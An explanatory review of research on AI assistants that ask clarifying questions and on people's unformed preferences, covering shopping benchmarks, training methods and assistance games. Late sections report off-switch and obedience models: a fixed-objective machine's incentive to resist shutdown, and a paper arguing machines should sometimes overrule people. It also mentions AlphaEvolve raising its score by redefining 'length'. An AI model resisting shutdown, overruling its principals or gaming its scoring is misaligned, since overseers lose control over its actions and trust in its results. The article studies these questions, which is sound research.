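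The model talks to the user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. Another language model plays the user and picks one, based only on the preferences the user has formed so far. The pair succeeds if the user picks the target. A model can therefore fail either by not finding the target or by leaving the user unable to recognise it.

None of the five models scored above 56% in any category, and the best score for books was 20%. Averaged over the three categories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it got all of the user's preferences at the start, but 27.6% of the time when it had a conversation of up to five turns instead.

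Not all of that drop is due to unformed preferences, since five turns may be too few to ask about everything. A fairer comparison is with a version in which the user could answer any question. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% in that version and 27.7% with the CoPref users, so its score roughly halved when asking questions was no longer enough.

In the conversations, the models asked plenty of questions and showed examples, but none explained technical features without being asked. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm something they had already said clearly. When the models showed an item, they tended to describe the features that the user had already mentioned, which taught the user nothing new. When Saracay and colleagues replaced these descriptions with complete ones, the share of preferences that GPT-4.1-mini's users formed rose from 44% to 61%, and the model's success rate rose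 from 36% to 46%.

When Saracay and colleagues gave two models the user's past purchases or ratings, both did worse in all three categories than they had without these records. A user model built from past behaviour may contain little information about features that the person has never considered.

Saracay and colleagues published these results in June 2026. Stronger models have come out since, but nobody seems to have published CoShop scores for them. A newer benchmark, *AcCoRD*, came out in August 2026 but tested slightly older models. It gives separate scores for preferences that the simulated user has but hasn't mentioned and for "triggered" preferences, which don't exist until the agent brings up the relevant fact. For example, a runner might want carbon-fibre plates only after learning that some shoes have them.

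In *AcCoRD*'s shopping test, the best model overall, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.80 out of 1 on unstated preferences and 0.23 on triggered ones. The scores for triggered preferences are rough because the test included only about 35 of them in total. Prompting models to check for uncertainty about the user's preferences before each step did not consistently improve results. *AcCoRD* calls triggered preferences the hardest kind for every model in both of its tests, but in the travel planning test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on them (0.65) than on preferences that were impossible to satisfy and called for a compromise (0.61).

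### Discovering a preference or constructing one?

CoShop fixes the target item before the conversation begins, and that item determines every preference the user can form. The assistant can affect whether a user discovers that they want lyocell, but not whether they want it. Suppose one assistant shows a shopper mostly wool sweaters and another shows an identical shopper mostly cotton ones. Real people might come to want different sweaters and be happy with them, much as the students in 1971 ranked the same bets differently depending on the task. In CoShop, both shoppers would always want the same sweater, and an assistant that led one of them to an equally good alternative would fail.

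CoShop therefore measures how well a model helps people discover preferences they were already disposed to have. This is harder than ordinary clarification and worth measuring, but it isn't quite what Slovic meant by construction. *AcCoRD* has the same limitation, because its designers write the triggered preferences in advance. Kim and colleagues, who train models with similar simulated users, say explicitly that they model discovery, not construction.

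Fixing the target makes sense because the right answer isn't obvious without one. If models were scored on the user's satisfaction at the end, a model could do well by talking people into whatever it found first. Researchers could avoid both problems by testing models with real people and asking them some weeks later whether they were still happy with their choice, but that is slow and expensive.

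The way CoShop sorts features is also open to question. It uses people's purchases, rather than their own reports, to infer what they would need to form a preference. Features that a person picks much more often than chance count as search features, those picked about as often as chance count as experience features, and rare or avoided ones count as credence features. A book's author is therefore a credence feature for all 100 readers, so a simulated reader can't form a preference about the author until the assistant explains it. Most real readers can, so this probably makes the models look less helpful than they would be with real readers. Other simplifications make the models' task easier, since simulated users form a preference after a single suitable message and never change their minds.

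### Starting with a rough attempt

If people discover what they want by reacting to things, an assistant can help by giving them something to react to. Kim and colleagues describe someone who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is too neutral, but when the assistant asks what tone they would like, they don't know. A very emotional draft is too much, and a toned-down one feels too distant. They realise only after reading both that they want an essay that reveals something personal but stays restrained.

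Kim and colleagues trained models to work this way. Their simulated users have wishes that run from general to specific, such as an animal, then a pet, then a cat. A user can ask for a cat only after the model has suggested or shown one, or has come close often enough. The model earns a reward for each wish the user discovers. In simulated conversations, the trained models generally helped users discover around 10% more than the best alternatives.

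The results with real people were less clear. Among people who wrote with the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% for the same model without the training. With 75 people split between three versions, that is a difference of about one person. Those using the trained model did spend less time on the task. Some said it had anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming.

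Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, observed eleven mathematicians using rough attempts on their own research problems. The mathematicians worked for three months with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves a computer program by generating thousands of variants and building on those that score well. To start an experiment, a mathematician needs a description of the problem, a simple first program and a function that scores each attempt. An AI assistant drafts all three from a short description, and the mathematician can test the draft quickly before starting a run that may last days.

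Some participants pasted in detailed descriptions, but most wrote very little and expected to refine it. One deliberately spent little time thinking about what to ask for, because it seemed easier to "see what it guessed" and fix the mistakes. Altogether, participants created more than 2,300 experiments, often many versions of the same one. Bäuerle and colleagues call this process "intentmaking", which means discovering, framing and refining what you want from an experiment by interacting with the system.

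In one case, AlphaEvolve was making no progress because its score didn't show whether an attempt was closer to a solution. The mathematician suggested giving partial credit to attempts that cut most of the edges of a shape, but pointed out that cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting all of them. A member of the AlphaEvolve team then proposed a heavy penalty for each missed edge. The mathematician already knew what a full solution was, but had to work out how much a near miss should count.

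In another case, AlphaEvolve raised its score by changing what "length" meant in the program. The mathematician hadn't ruled this out, but certainly would have if asked. The attempt revealed a preference they already held, just as suggesting four o'clock might reveal that someone has to collect a child at half past three.

The mathematicians usually began with a clear objective, such as fitting as many spheres as possible around another sphere. Nielsen's *Intentmaking, Sensemaking, and AI Boundary Objects* separates a person's broad ambition from the criteria for success and from the form in which an AI system can pursue it. The mathematicians mainly lacked the last two. The study therefore shows that experts can work out a specification through trial and error, but it provides less evidence about people who don't know what they want. The researchers also built the interface they were studying,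 stayed in touch with the participants throughout and had no comparison group.

Rough attempts are useful only if they take little effort to make and are easy to throw away. A draft essay takes a minute to read, but an assistant shouldn't book a meeting to find out whether the person wants one. Even a draft that takes no effort may have a downside, because it can influence what the person ends up wanting.

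### When the task itself is undefined

Both benchmarks assume that the user wants to buy or book something, and Horvitz's decision rule starts from a goal that the designer has already named. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue more generally in *Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding* that proactive systems choose actions within a task whose goals, relevant features and standards of success somebody has already settled. They apply this to systems that predict what a person will need, systems that pursue a goal over many steps, and mixed-initiative systems that decide who should lead.

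Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that the person wants to meet a colleague on Thursday and has narrowed the time down to two slots. Neither the assistant nor the person has considered that the colleague may need only a single figure, which the person could email. The 95% may be well calibrated, but it describes the chance that the person wants a meeting, and nothing in the calculation would prompt either of them to ask whether the meeting is necessary. Kaur and colleagues argue that low uncertainty about the options on a list is not evidence that the list is complete.

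One account sorts what a person does and doesn't know into four kinds: things they know that they know, gaps they are aware of, things they know without realising it, and gaps they are unaware of. On this account, mixed-initiative systems can help with the first three, since a good question can bring out something a person knew but hadn't thought of. These systems can give only limited help with the fourth, according to the same account, and other kinds of proactive system can give none.

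This is a position paper without experiments, and it somewhat overstates how closed existing systems are. A CoPref assistant that explains lug depth tells a new hiker about something they didn't know they were missing, although the feature was already in a catalogue. The mathematicians using AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrote their standard of success with the interface's help, although it was mostly they who noticed that it needed changing. Neither system had to recognise by itself that the person was working on the wrong problem.

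A language model could easily list things that the person may have overlooked about the budget meeting, but most of them wouldn't matter, and reading the list would take longer than arranging the meeting. Kaur and colleagues recognise this danger and borrow a model from research on initiative at work. In that model, an employee has some fixed duties, a surrounding area where initiative is welcome because mistakes are easy to correct, and an outer limit beyond which initiative becomes overreach. Asking "Would it be enough to send the figure?" is well within the area where initiative is welcome, because the person can say no and carry on. Declining the meeting and sending the figure without asking would be overreach, even if the assistant was right that nobody needed to meet.

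## How can a system learn which questions to ask?

An assistant arranging the budget meeting could ask about the time, the length, the room, who else should come and whether the figures should arrive beforehand. Most people would lose patience after two or three of these questions. Horvitz's thresholds determine when asking is better than acting or staying silent, but calculating them requires already knowing how useful a question is. To choose between questions, a system has to work out what it would do differently after each possible answer.

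### What a question is worth

The value of a question is the expected value of the best choice after the answer, minus the expected value of the best choice now, minus the cost of asking. In symbols, let h be what the system already knows, a the question, o the answer, and U(y) the value to the person of choice y. Then

V(a) = E_o[max_y E(U(y) | h, a, o)] − max_y E(U(y) | h) − cost(a)

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use this formula without the last term, and limit the number of questions instead. (One of the colleagues is Pattie Maes, who argued for software agents in the 1997 debates.)

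Suppose the assistant has to choose between a short phone call and a long meeting in person. By its estimate, the person probably wants the budget settled quickly, but they may want to talk it through.

| | Probability | X: phone call | Y: meeting in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0.6 | 10 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 9 |

If the assistant doesn't ask, the call is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 and the meeting is worth 6.0, so it should arrange the call. If it asks and gets a reliable answer, it can give each type the better option, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6. Asking is therefore worth 2.8, minus a penalty for the time and effort it takes.

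Now suppose the answer is right only 75% of the time. If it points to type 1, the call is still the better choice. If it points to type 2, the meeting is. Adding up the four combinations of type and answer gives

(0.45 × 10 + 0.10 × 2) + (0.15 × 4 + 0.30 × 9) = 8.0

so the question is worth 1.2 before its cost. A random answer tells the assistant nothing, the call remains the best choice at 6.8, and the question is worth nothing. In fact, any answer that is right less than about 56% of the time is worthless here, because the call would remain the better bet whatever the person said.

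Someone who has never considered whether they would rather phone or meet will often answer anyway, and the answer may be close to random. An assistant that trusts a random answer will arrange the call half the time and the meeting half the time, for an average of 6.4, which is worse for the person than if it hadn't asked. Asking how sure they are may not reveal the problem, as with Lichtenstein and Slovic's students. Asking again doesn't help much either. Even if the errors in two 75% answers were independent, the second answer would add only 0.15.

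It may be better to make the answer more reliable, perhaps by providing the kind of examples and explanations that helped the shoppers Saracay and colleagues studied. But like Horvitz's rule, the formula assumes that there is already an answer to find.

### Why models assume instead of asking

Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for replies that people rate highly. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that this leads models to answer when they should ask, because the reward mostly depends on a single reply rather than the whole conversation. A question leaves the task unfinished, so it looks worse than a complete answer, even one based on a wrong guess.

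In one example from Wu and colleagues, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model writes a complete program that also converts everything to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, none of which the user requested. A model trained to collaborate first asks about the user's requirements. They scored the program higher than the question for immediate helpfulness, but gave both zero for task success because the program was wrong and the question wasn't a program. The question scored much higher only when they took the next few turns into account.

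Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much harm early guesses do. They split each of 600 tasks, including coding, database queries and arithmetic problems, into pieces that a simulated user revealed one message at a time. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants to know how long it will take to have 60. Only the last message adds that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before then will give three hours instead of the correct five.

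Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, models scored 39% lower on average when they got a task in pieces over a conversation than when they got it all at once. Models that got all the pieces in a single list did about 95% as well as on the original task, so splitting the tasks had not removed important information. Scores in the best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, so the same model could solve a task in one conversation and fail it in the next.

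Laban and colleagues found that models tended to propose full solutions too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely too heavily on those first attempts. Reasoning models did no better. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it got all the information at once and 59.1 when it got one piece at a time. Adding a final message that restated every piece raised the lower score only to 76.6, even though the model then had all the information in one place. Much of the remaining gap therefore probably came from the earlier attempts still in the conversation. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to summarize everything they have told it, then paste the summary into a new conversation.

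Giving one piece of information per message is an unusually slow way to explain a task, but two models also got lost when the task was split into only two pieces. The test was otherwise lenient, because every conversation eventually supplied all the information and a model succeeded if any of its attempts was right.

Later tests have found the same problem, though the size of the drop varies. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports drops of at least 31% in five fairly small models. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the models could search for documents, and by 17% when they couldn't. These drops may be smaller because the tasks were different, not because newer models have mostly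 solved the problem. Laban and colleagues had already suggested that models get less lost when they only have to find an answer than when they have to write something. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, though the follow-up questions may also have been harder.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models have the ability they need, and that the failure comes from the interaction between user and model. The evidence mostly supports this, since the same models do well when given the same information in one message.

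### Teaching a model to wait

If a model can already solve a problem when it gets all the information at once, it can learn from that performance to do better in conversation. Chen and colleagues first trained models on conversations in which the assistant waits, or asks for a missing detail, until it has everything it needs. This made the models wait too often. In the next stage, each model answered the same problem twice, once with all the information in a single message and once after a conversation. Training then pushed the model's probabilities for each next word of the answer after the conversation toward its probabilities with the single message.

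On arithmetic problems, the trained models reached 92–100% of their original single-message performance. But in these conversations the models always received the missing details eventually, whether or not they asked a good question, so the method teaches a model to delay answering more than it teaches it what to ask.

### Rewarding questions for what they lead to

Wu and colleagues' method, CollabLLM, rewards a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. After the model writes a possible reply, another language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward for the reply is the average score of these possible futures:

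score = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

Task success compares the final result with a target, such as the solution to a maths problem. Length measures how much text the user has to read and write, and λ sets how heavily that text is penalised. A language model rates interactivity, or how engaging the conversation is, from 0 to 1. A question is therefore worth asking if the gains in task success and interactivity outweigh the penalty for the extra text.

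Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in this way. The original model got 11.0% of difficult maths problems right when discussing them with a simulated user. Instructing it to ask questions raised this to 12.5%, and training raised it to 16.5%. Across the maths, coding and writing tests, training improved task performance by an average of 18.5% over the instructed version.

They also tested whether the model had learned when to ask, using questions about a text that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear.

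| | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Answered when the question was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.44% | 95.60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.26% | 90.40% |
| CollabLLM | 52.84% | 72.32% |

CollabLLM asks for clarification on ambiguous questions over three times as often as the original model, but it also asks needlessly on 28% of clear questions, up from 10%. If failing to ask and asking needlessly are equally bad, the training helps only when more than a third of questions are ambiguous. If one question in ten is ambiguous, the original model correctly chooses whether to ask 83% of the time and the trained one 70%. This comparison is somewhat harsh on the trained model, because a needless question usually does less harm than a wrong guess. Still, a model can get better at spotting ambiguity while becoming more annoying to use.

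People still seemed to like CollabLLM. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people spent 10.4% less time. They took longest with the version that had only been prompted to ask questions, and one user complained that it kept repeating them. A CollabLLM user also complained about having to repeat information they had already given it.

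### Making the most of a few questions

CollabLLM's reward mixes several things, so it is hard to tell how much a particular question helped. M R and colleagues measure this more directly. They start with a very detailed description of a photograph, hide between one and 15 details, and turn the rest into an ordinary request for an image. The assistant asks a simulated user about what is missing, then writes its own description. Its reward is

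recovered share = hidden details in the final description / all hidden details

The assistant gets one question for each hidden detail, though it doesn't know how many details there are. Asking carries no explicit penalty, but a question about something unimportant wastes one of a limited number. The reward comes only at the end, so a question can also earn credit by leading to a better one later. Some details, such as a blue sky, are easy to guess. To avoid rewarding lucky guesses, the method runs 32 conversations about each image and compares each result with the average.

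After training, Qwen3-8B recovered 78.2% of the hidden details, up from 27.7%. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered 13.6%, about the same as before training (14.8%), so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guessing. When allowed to decide when to stop, the trained model stopped too early and recovered between 7 and 13 percentage points less on average, depending on the version of the model and the user's patience.

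M R and colleagues then tested the assistant on 76 people. Each person looked at a target image, wrote a request for it and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. They answered 2.81 questions on average with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the original one, and finished in 7.3 minutes instead of 8.9. The resulting images were also slightly closer to the target. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the conversation improved the image by 0.016 with the trained assistant and 0.0085 with the original.

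The trained assistant asked fewer questions, but people had more to read and write. Its questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, so the whole exchange came to 267 words instead of 195. A system that counts only questions could learn to pack several into one message. CollabLLM's length penalty would discourage this, but it wouldn't account for short questions that take a lot of thought to answer.

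### Penalising needless questions

Another approach is to label each turn of a conversation with the right kind of response. *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a search assistant to choose between answering, asking for clarification and saying that it can't find an answer. The right choice earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.5, on top of separate rewards for good searches and good answers. The penalty is meant to discourage needless questions and refusals.

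Training raised the share of ambiguous turns on which the assistant asked for clarification from 3.67% to 83.19%. The share of cases in which it declined to answer when it should have rose only from 1.42% to 11.51%. These figures don't measure how often it asked when it should have answered, which the penalty was meant to prevent. Newer Qwen3 models asked on 80–84% of ambiguous turns without this training, so much of the improvement may only make up for starting with an older model.

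The formula also deducts the same half point whether the assistant asks a needless question or answers when it should have asked. If asking and answering are the only two plausible responses, this part of the reward favours whichever is more likely to be right, however large the penalty. To make the assistant more reluctant to ask, a designer would have to penalise needless questions more heavily than premature answers. How much more depends on the person and the situation, as Horvitz's thresholds do.

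### Finding preferences and remembering how to ask

The order of questions matters too. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a visitor to Mumbai who asks for restaurant recommendations without mentioning that they avoid spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then the kind of restaurant, then dietary restrictions, so its third question revealed the preference. Qwen2.5-7B asked about regions of India, dishes from one region and local festivals, and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question.

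Their benchmark gives a simulated user up to three hidden preferences and lets the assistant ask up to ten questions. After each answer, the assistant attempts the task and another model judges whether the result meets every preference. Success ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of things to discover. With three preferences, the models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions and 20–50% of the time on shopping. The most common mistakes were forgetting a preference the assistant had discovered or following it only partly. All four models tested were small or are now old, so current models may score higher.

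*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a model to ask general questions before specific ones. The researchers take a complete profile of someone's taste in films and remove details one at a time, from the most specific to the most general. The model then learns to rebuild the profile in reverse, by asking the question that would restore the next missing detail. It might ask about genres before directors.

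People also differ in how they want an assistant to consult them. One person may want to approve every message to their family but let the assistant handle work emails alone. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants could learn and remember 14 such preferences, including how much to do unprompted and how to ask for missing information. Four simulated users, based on renamed characters from *The Office* and *The Big Bang Theory*, each went through 99 sessions covering four months. They never stated their preferences, but reacted when the assistant got them wrong.

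Choosing settings at random would be right 45.2% of the time. Assistants without memory were right 49.6% of the time, and those that kept a file of notes and read all of it each time were right 59.2% of the time. Three systems that searched their memories for relevant entries did no better than the assistants without memory. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder, but one of these systems later retrieved the reminder without the objection, and the assistant inferred that the user wanted more reminders.

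Assistants with the file of notes applied work preferences at home and home preferences at work. When a user wanted different things in the two settings, these assistants got both right 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for assistants without memory.

Even when told what the user wanted, the assistant often didn't behave accordingly, although it chose the right setting almost every time. Two of the five settings with the worst results concerned how to ask for missing information. In those cases, the models mostly asked too little and acted on assumptions. Better memory alone therefore won't fix the habit that Laban and colleagues found.

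### What simulated users leave out

Most of this training and testing relies on language models playing the user, because real people can't take part in hundreds of thousands of practice conversations. The simulated users usually look up their answers in a stored description, so they are almost always right. In the example of the call and the meeting, a model trained on such users would learn that the question is worth 2.8. The question is worth only 1.2 with a person whose answers are right 75% of the time, so if asking carries a penalty of 2, the model will ask that person when it shouldn't.

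Wu and colleagues tell their simulated users to behave like people with limited knowledge and changing needs, but still score the result against a fixed target. Montazeralghaem and colleagues' simulated user says "I don't know" when its profile doesn't contain an answer, and they interpret this as the user having no preference. A real person might say the same about a preference they haven't formed yet, and an assistant that learns to move on after "I don't know" will miss it.

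Simulated users also don't stop answering questions the way real people do. M R and colleagues trained a version of their assistant with impatient users, who might stop at any point, and expected it to learn to ask the most important questions first. Even with impatient users, it did slightly worse than the version trained with patient ones. The simulated users ran out of patience at random, however good the questions were. The real participants stopped sooner with the better assistant, perhaps because they felt they had already told it enough.

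Both CollabLLM and M R and colleagues' assistant improved conversations with real people, so simulated users can teach a system some useful habits. But M R and colleagues' participants could look at the target image throughout, so nearly every question had a right answer. The people who wrote with CollabLLM started with only a rough idea, which is closer to an unformed preference. One of them praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of". The writers' ratings don't show how reliable their answers were. Researchers could test this by asking people the same question in different ways, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did with their bets, and then build simulated users that are equally inconsistent.

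## Should an uncertain system leave the decision to the person?

Asking a person a question, or handing them the whole decision, is worthwhile only if their answer is reliable enough to improve the system's choice. For example, an assistant that isn't sure whether someone wants the budget meeting could book it, drop the matter, or show them the proposed booking and let them decide. Letting them decide is provably the best option if they know what they want, but the proof doesn't cover people who are unsure.

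### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined a game between a person and a machine. Researchers now call this kind of game an assistance game. Both players get the same reward, which depends on something only the person knows, such as how much they prefer one outcome to another. The machine starts with a range of guesses about what the person values and updates them as it watches the person. Nobody has to program the machine to learn or to ask questions, because it gets more reward when it knows what the person values.

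A system that follows Horvitz's rule also looks for evidence of what the person wants, but somebody fixes the utilities in advance, and the system treats the person's behaviour as a clue, like the words in an email. In an assistance game, the machine is uncertain about the utilities themselves, and the person knows it is watching. The person can therefore act just to teach it, and their reactions to it, such as stopping it, are also evidence.

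In one of the paper's examples, a person and a machine make paperclips and staples. The person goes first and can make two items, and then the machine can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48, while the machine considers every way of splitting a total value of 1 between them equally likely. If the person makes two paperclips, as they would if working alone, the machine infers that they prefer paperclips, probably by a lot, and makes 90, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, their two items are worth 0.04 less, but the machine learns that they value both kinds about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

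### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this framework to work out when a machine would let a person switch it off. A machine with a fixed objective usually has a reason to prevent this, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off. In the game, a machine planning an action can take it, switch itself off, or tell the person the plan and wait for them to allow or stop it. An assistant that could book a meeting has much the same options.

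Let U be how much better or worse the action is for the person than doing nothing. The machine has only a probability for each possible value of U. Acting is worth the average of these values weighted by their probabilities, E[U], and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine waits for the person to decide, a rational person who knows U will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)].

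Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring to the person is never worse than acting or doing nothing, and it is better than both whenever the action might be either good or bad. This holds even if the machine is 99% sure that the action is good, because the person will stop it only in the 1% of cases where it is bad.

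Suppose booking the meeting is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. In the last row of the table, the person chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the meeting is good or bad for them.

| | Good for the person (0.6) | Bad for the person (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book it | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 10 | 0 | 6 |
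| Defer to a person who errs | 10(1 − e) | −10e | 6 − 10e |

Deferring to a person who always judges correctly is worth 4 more than booking the meeting, because that person prevents a loss of 10 in 40% of cases. If the person makes mistakes with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e and booking is worth 2, so deferring is better only when e is below 0.4.

### How often can the person be wrong?

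More generally, let p be the probability that the action is good, B the benefit if it is, and L the loss if it isn't. When acting is better than doing nothing, deferring is better still only if

e < (1 − p)L / (pB + (1 − p)L)

If the benefit and the loss are equal, the right-hand side is 1 − p, so the assistant should defer only to someone who is wrong less often than it would be if it went ahead. For an assistant that is 95% sure, that means someone who is wrong less than 5% of the time. If the loss is nine times the benefit, this limit rises to 32%.

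This reason for deferring to people is weaker when they don't know what they want, because the less they know, the higher e is. Someone with an unformed preference may answer more or less at random, and deferring to a coin toss is worth 1 in the example, less than simply booking the meeting. The reason also weakens as assistants improve, because the higher p is, the lower e must be for deferring to be worthwhile.

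Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that a system shouldn't always defer to the person. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. A designer also can't solve the problem by making the machine less sure of itself than the evidence warrants, because it would then defer more often but be less useful, especially if it had many actions to choose from.

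In one model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The chance of a wrong choice is 1 / (1 + exp(|U|/β)), where |U| is the size of the stakes and β measures how error-prone the person is. If β is 10, the person is wrong 48% of the time when the stakes are 1, 27% when they are 10, and less than 1% when they are 50. Deferring to the person would then be safest when the stakes are highest. But Slovic's argument about constructed preferences applies mainly to important, unfamiliar choices, so people may have the least idea what they want in some of the cases where the model treats them as most reliable.

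Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, extended the game to people who can't tell two options apart. Such a person could choose either option, so deferring to them has no single value. Whether the machine should defer then depends on whether it compares the value of acting with that of the worse outcome or the better one, and the mathematics doesn't determine which. They also added a penalty for communicating. In the meeting example, a penalty of 1 for asking lowers the highest acceptable error rate from 0.4 to 0.3.

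A machine that ignores its own uncertainty has no reason to defer to people who make mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues simulated machines that learned a person's tastes from 30 noisy choices. Machines that kept a single best estimate of those tastes never deferred in 1,000 trials, while those that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

### The case for overruling people

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) takes the argument from human error further. In its model, a person gives a series of orders, and a machine can either follow each one or do what it estimates the person would really prefer. The paper proves that if the person isn't perfectly rational, the best possible machine will sometimes disobey. It can do better than the person by learning from many orders and averaging out the mistakes. The more mistakes people make, the more the machine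 can gain by overruling them, but it also takes longer to learn their preferences because each order contains less information about them.

Averaging works only if the mistakes scatter around a stable preference. If the person has no preference yet, the average can't reveal one, and a regular pattern in their choices may come from how somebody presented the options. Unformed preferences therefore weaken the case for overruling people as well as the case for deferring to them. In the meeting example, the assistant's 0.6 could be the chance that the person will later be glad they met, which the assistant might have good evidence about. But if it is meant to be the chance that they want the meeting now, and they haven't decided, there is no preference for it to estimate.

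The machine's model of the person may also be wrong. Milli and colleagues found that a machine obeys too little when its model leaves out something the person cares about, and can then do worse than one that always obeys. Suppose an assistant's model covers only the time and length of meetings. If someone refuses a slot to avoid a former boss, the assistant will count the refusal as a mistake. A machine whose model includes irrelevant features errs toward obedience, but still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make sure the machines err toward obedience.

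People who are still learning what they like make a different kind of mistake, and an assistant that averages their choices can make it permanent. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) model a person who learns the value of each option by trying it, while a machine sees only which option they ask for and can choose a different one. Suppose someone has one bad lunch at a new café and goes back to their usual one. An assistant that books whichever café they choose most often will keep sending them to the usual one. Chan and colleagues prove that this can go on forever, so the person may never learn that the new café is usually better.

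The machines that did best in the simulations first tried options on the person's behalf, then watched what the person chose, and finally acted on what they had seen. Most people wouldn't accept an assistant that replaced their lunch booking, but a suggestion could serve the same purpose. The model assumes that each option has a fixed value for the person to discover, so it covers people who don't yet know their preferences but not people who construct them.

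### Informing the person first

If people choose badly because they lack information, the assistant can provide it before asking them to decide. In the meeting example, an explanation that cut the person's error rate from 0.45 to 0.2 would raise the value of deferring from 1.5 to 4, making it a better choice than booking.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each side knows something the other doesn't. In its main example, an assistant has code for deleting some files and knows whether the code is for the old or the new version of the operating system. Only the person knows which version they have. The four combinations of code and operating system versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

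| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Person has the old version | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Person has the new version | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission without saying which code it has, people with the old version should refuse and people with the new one should agree. This policy is worth 1 on average. Running old code without asking and asking only about new code is worth 1.75. But if the assistant can tell the person which code it has, the person can refuse both bad combinations, and always asking is worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, when the assistant can pass on everything it knows, always deferring is one of the best policies.

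Giving people only some of the information can have the opposite effect. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the person knows only the first digit of their version number, the assistant should always ask. If they know the full number, the best policy is to run one type of code without asking. Knowing the full number raises the average result from 1 to 1.33, but the person makes fewer of the decisions.

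These results assume that people are rational and that asking them has no downside. They also concern missing facts, so they apply best to someone who would know what they wanted if they knew more. For example, telling the person that the colleague needs only one figure might settle whether to meet. But if the person knows all the facts and still has no view, further explanation may just steer them.

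### Keeping options open

An assistant can also help without knowing the person's goal, by making it easier for them to do whatever they decide on. Researchers call a person's ability to affect what happens around them "empowerment". *AvE* (2020) trains assistants to increase it, for example by opening doors without knowing which one the person will use. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) develops a version that can handle more complex settings, including the cooking game Overcooked.

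*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming. Its assistant learns to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. To find these points, a language model estimates how likely each next piece of existing code was. If the probabilities are 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their running products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.68 and 0.34. With a cut-off of 0.5, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the person.

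In a test with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 31% more often and later deleted less of what they had accepted. It did this without having to ask what the person was trying to do. The study was small, but the results are encouraging.

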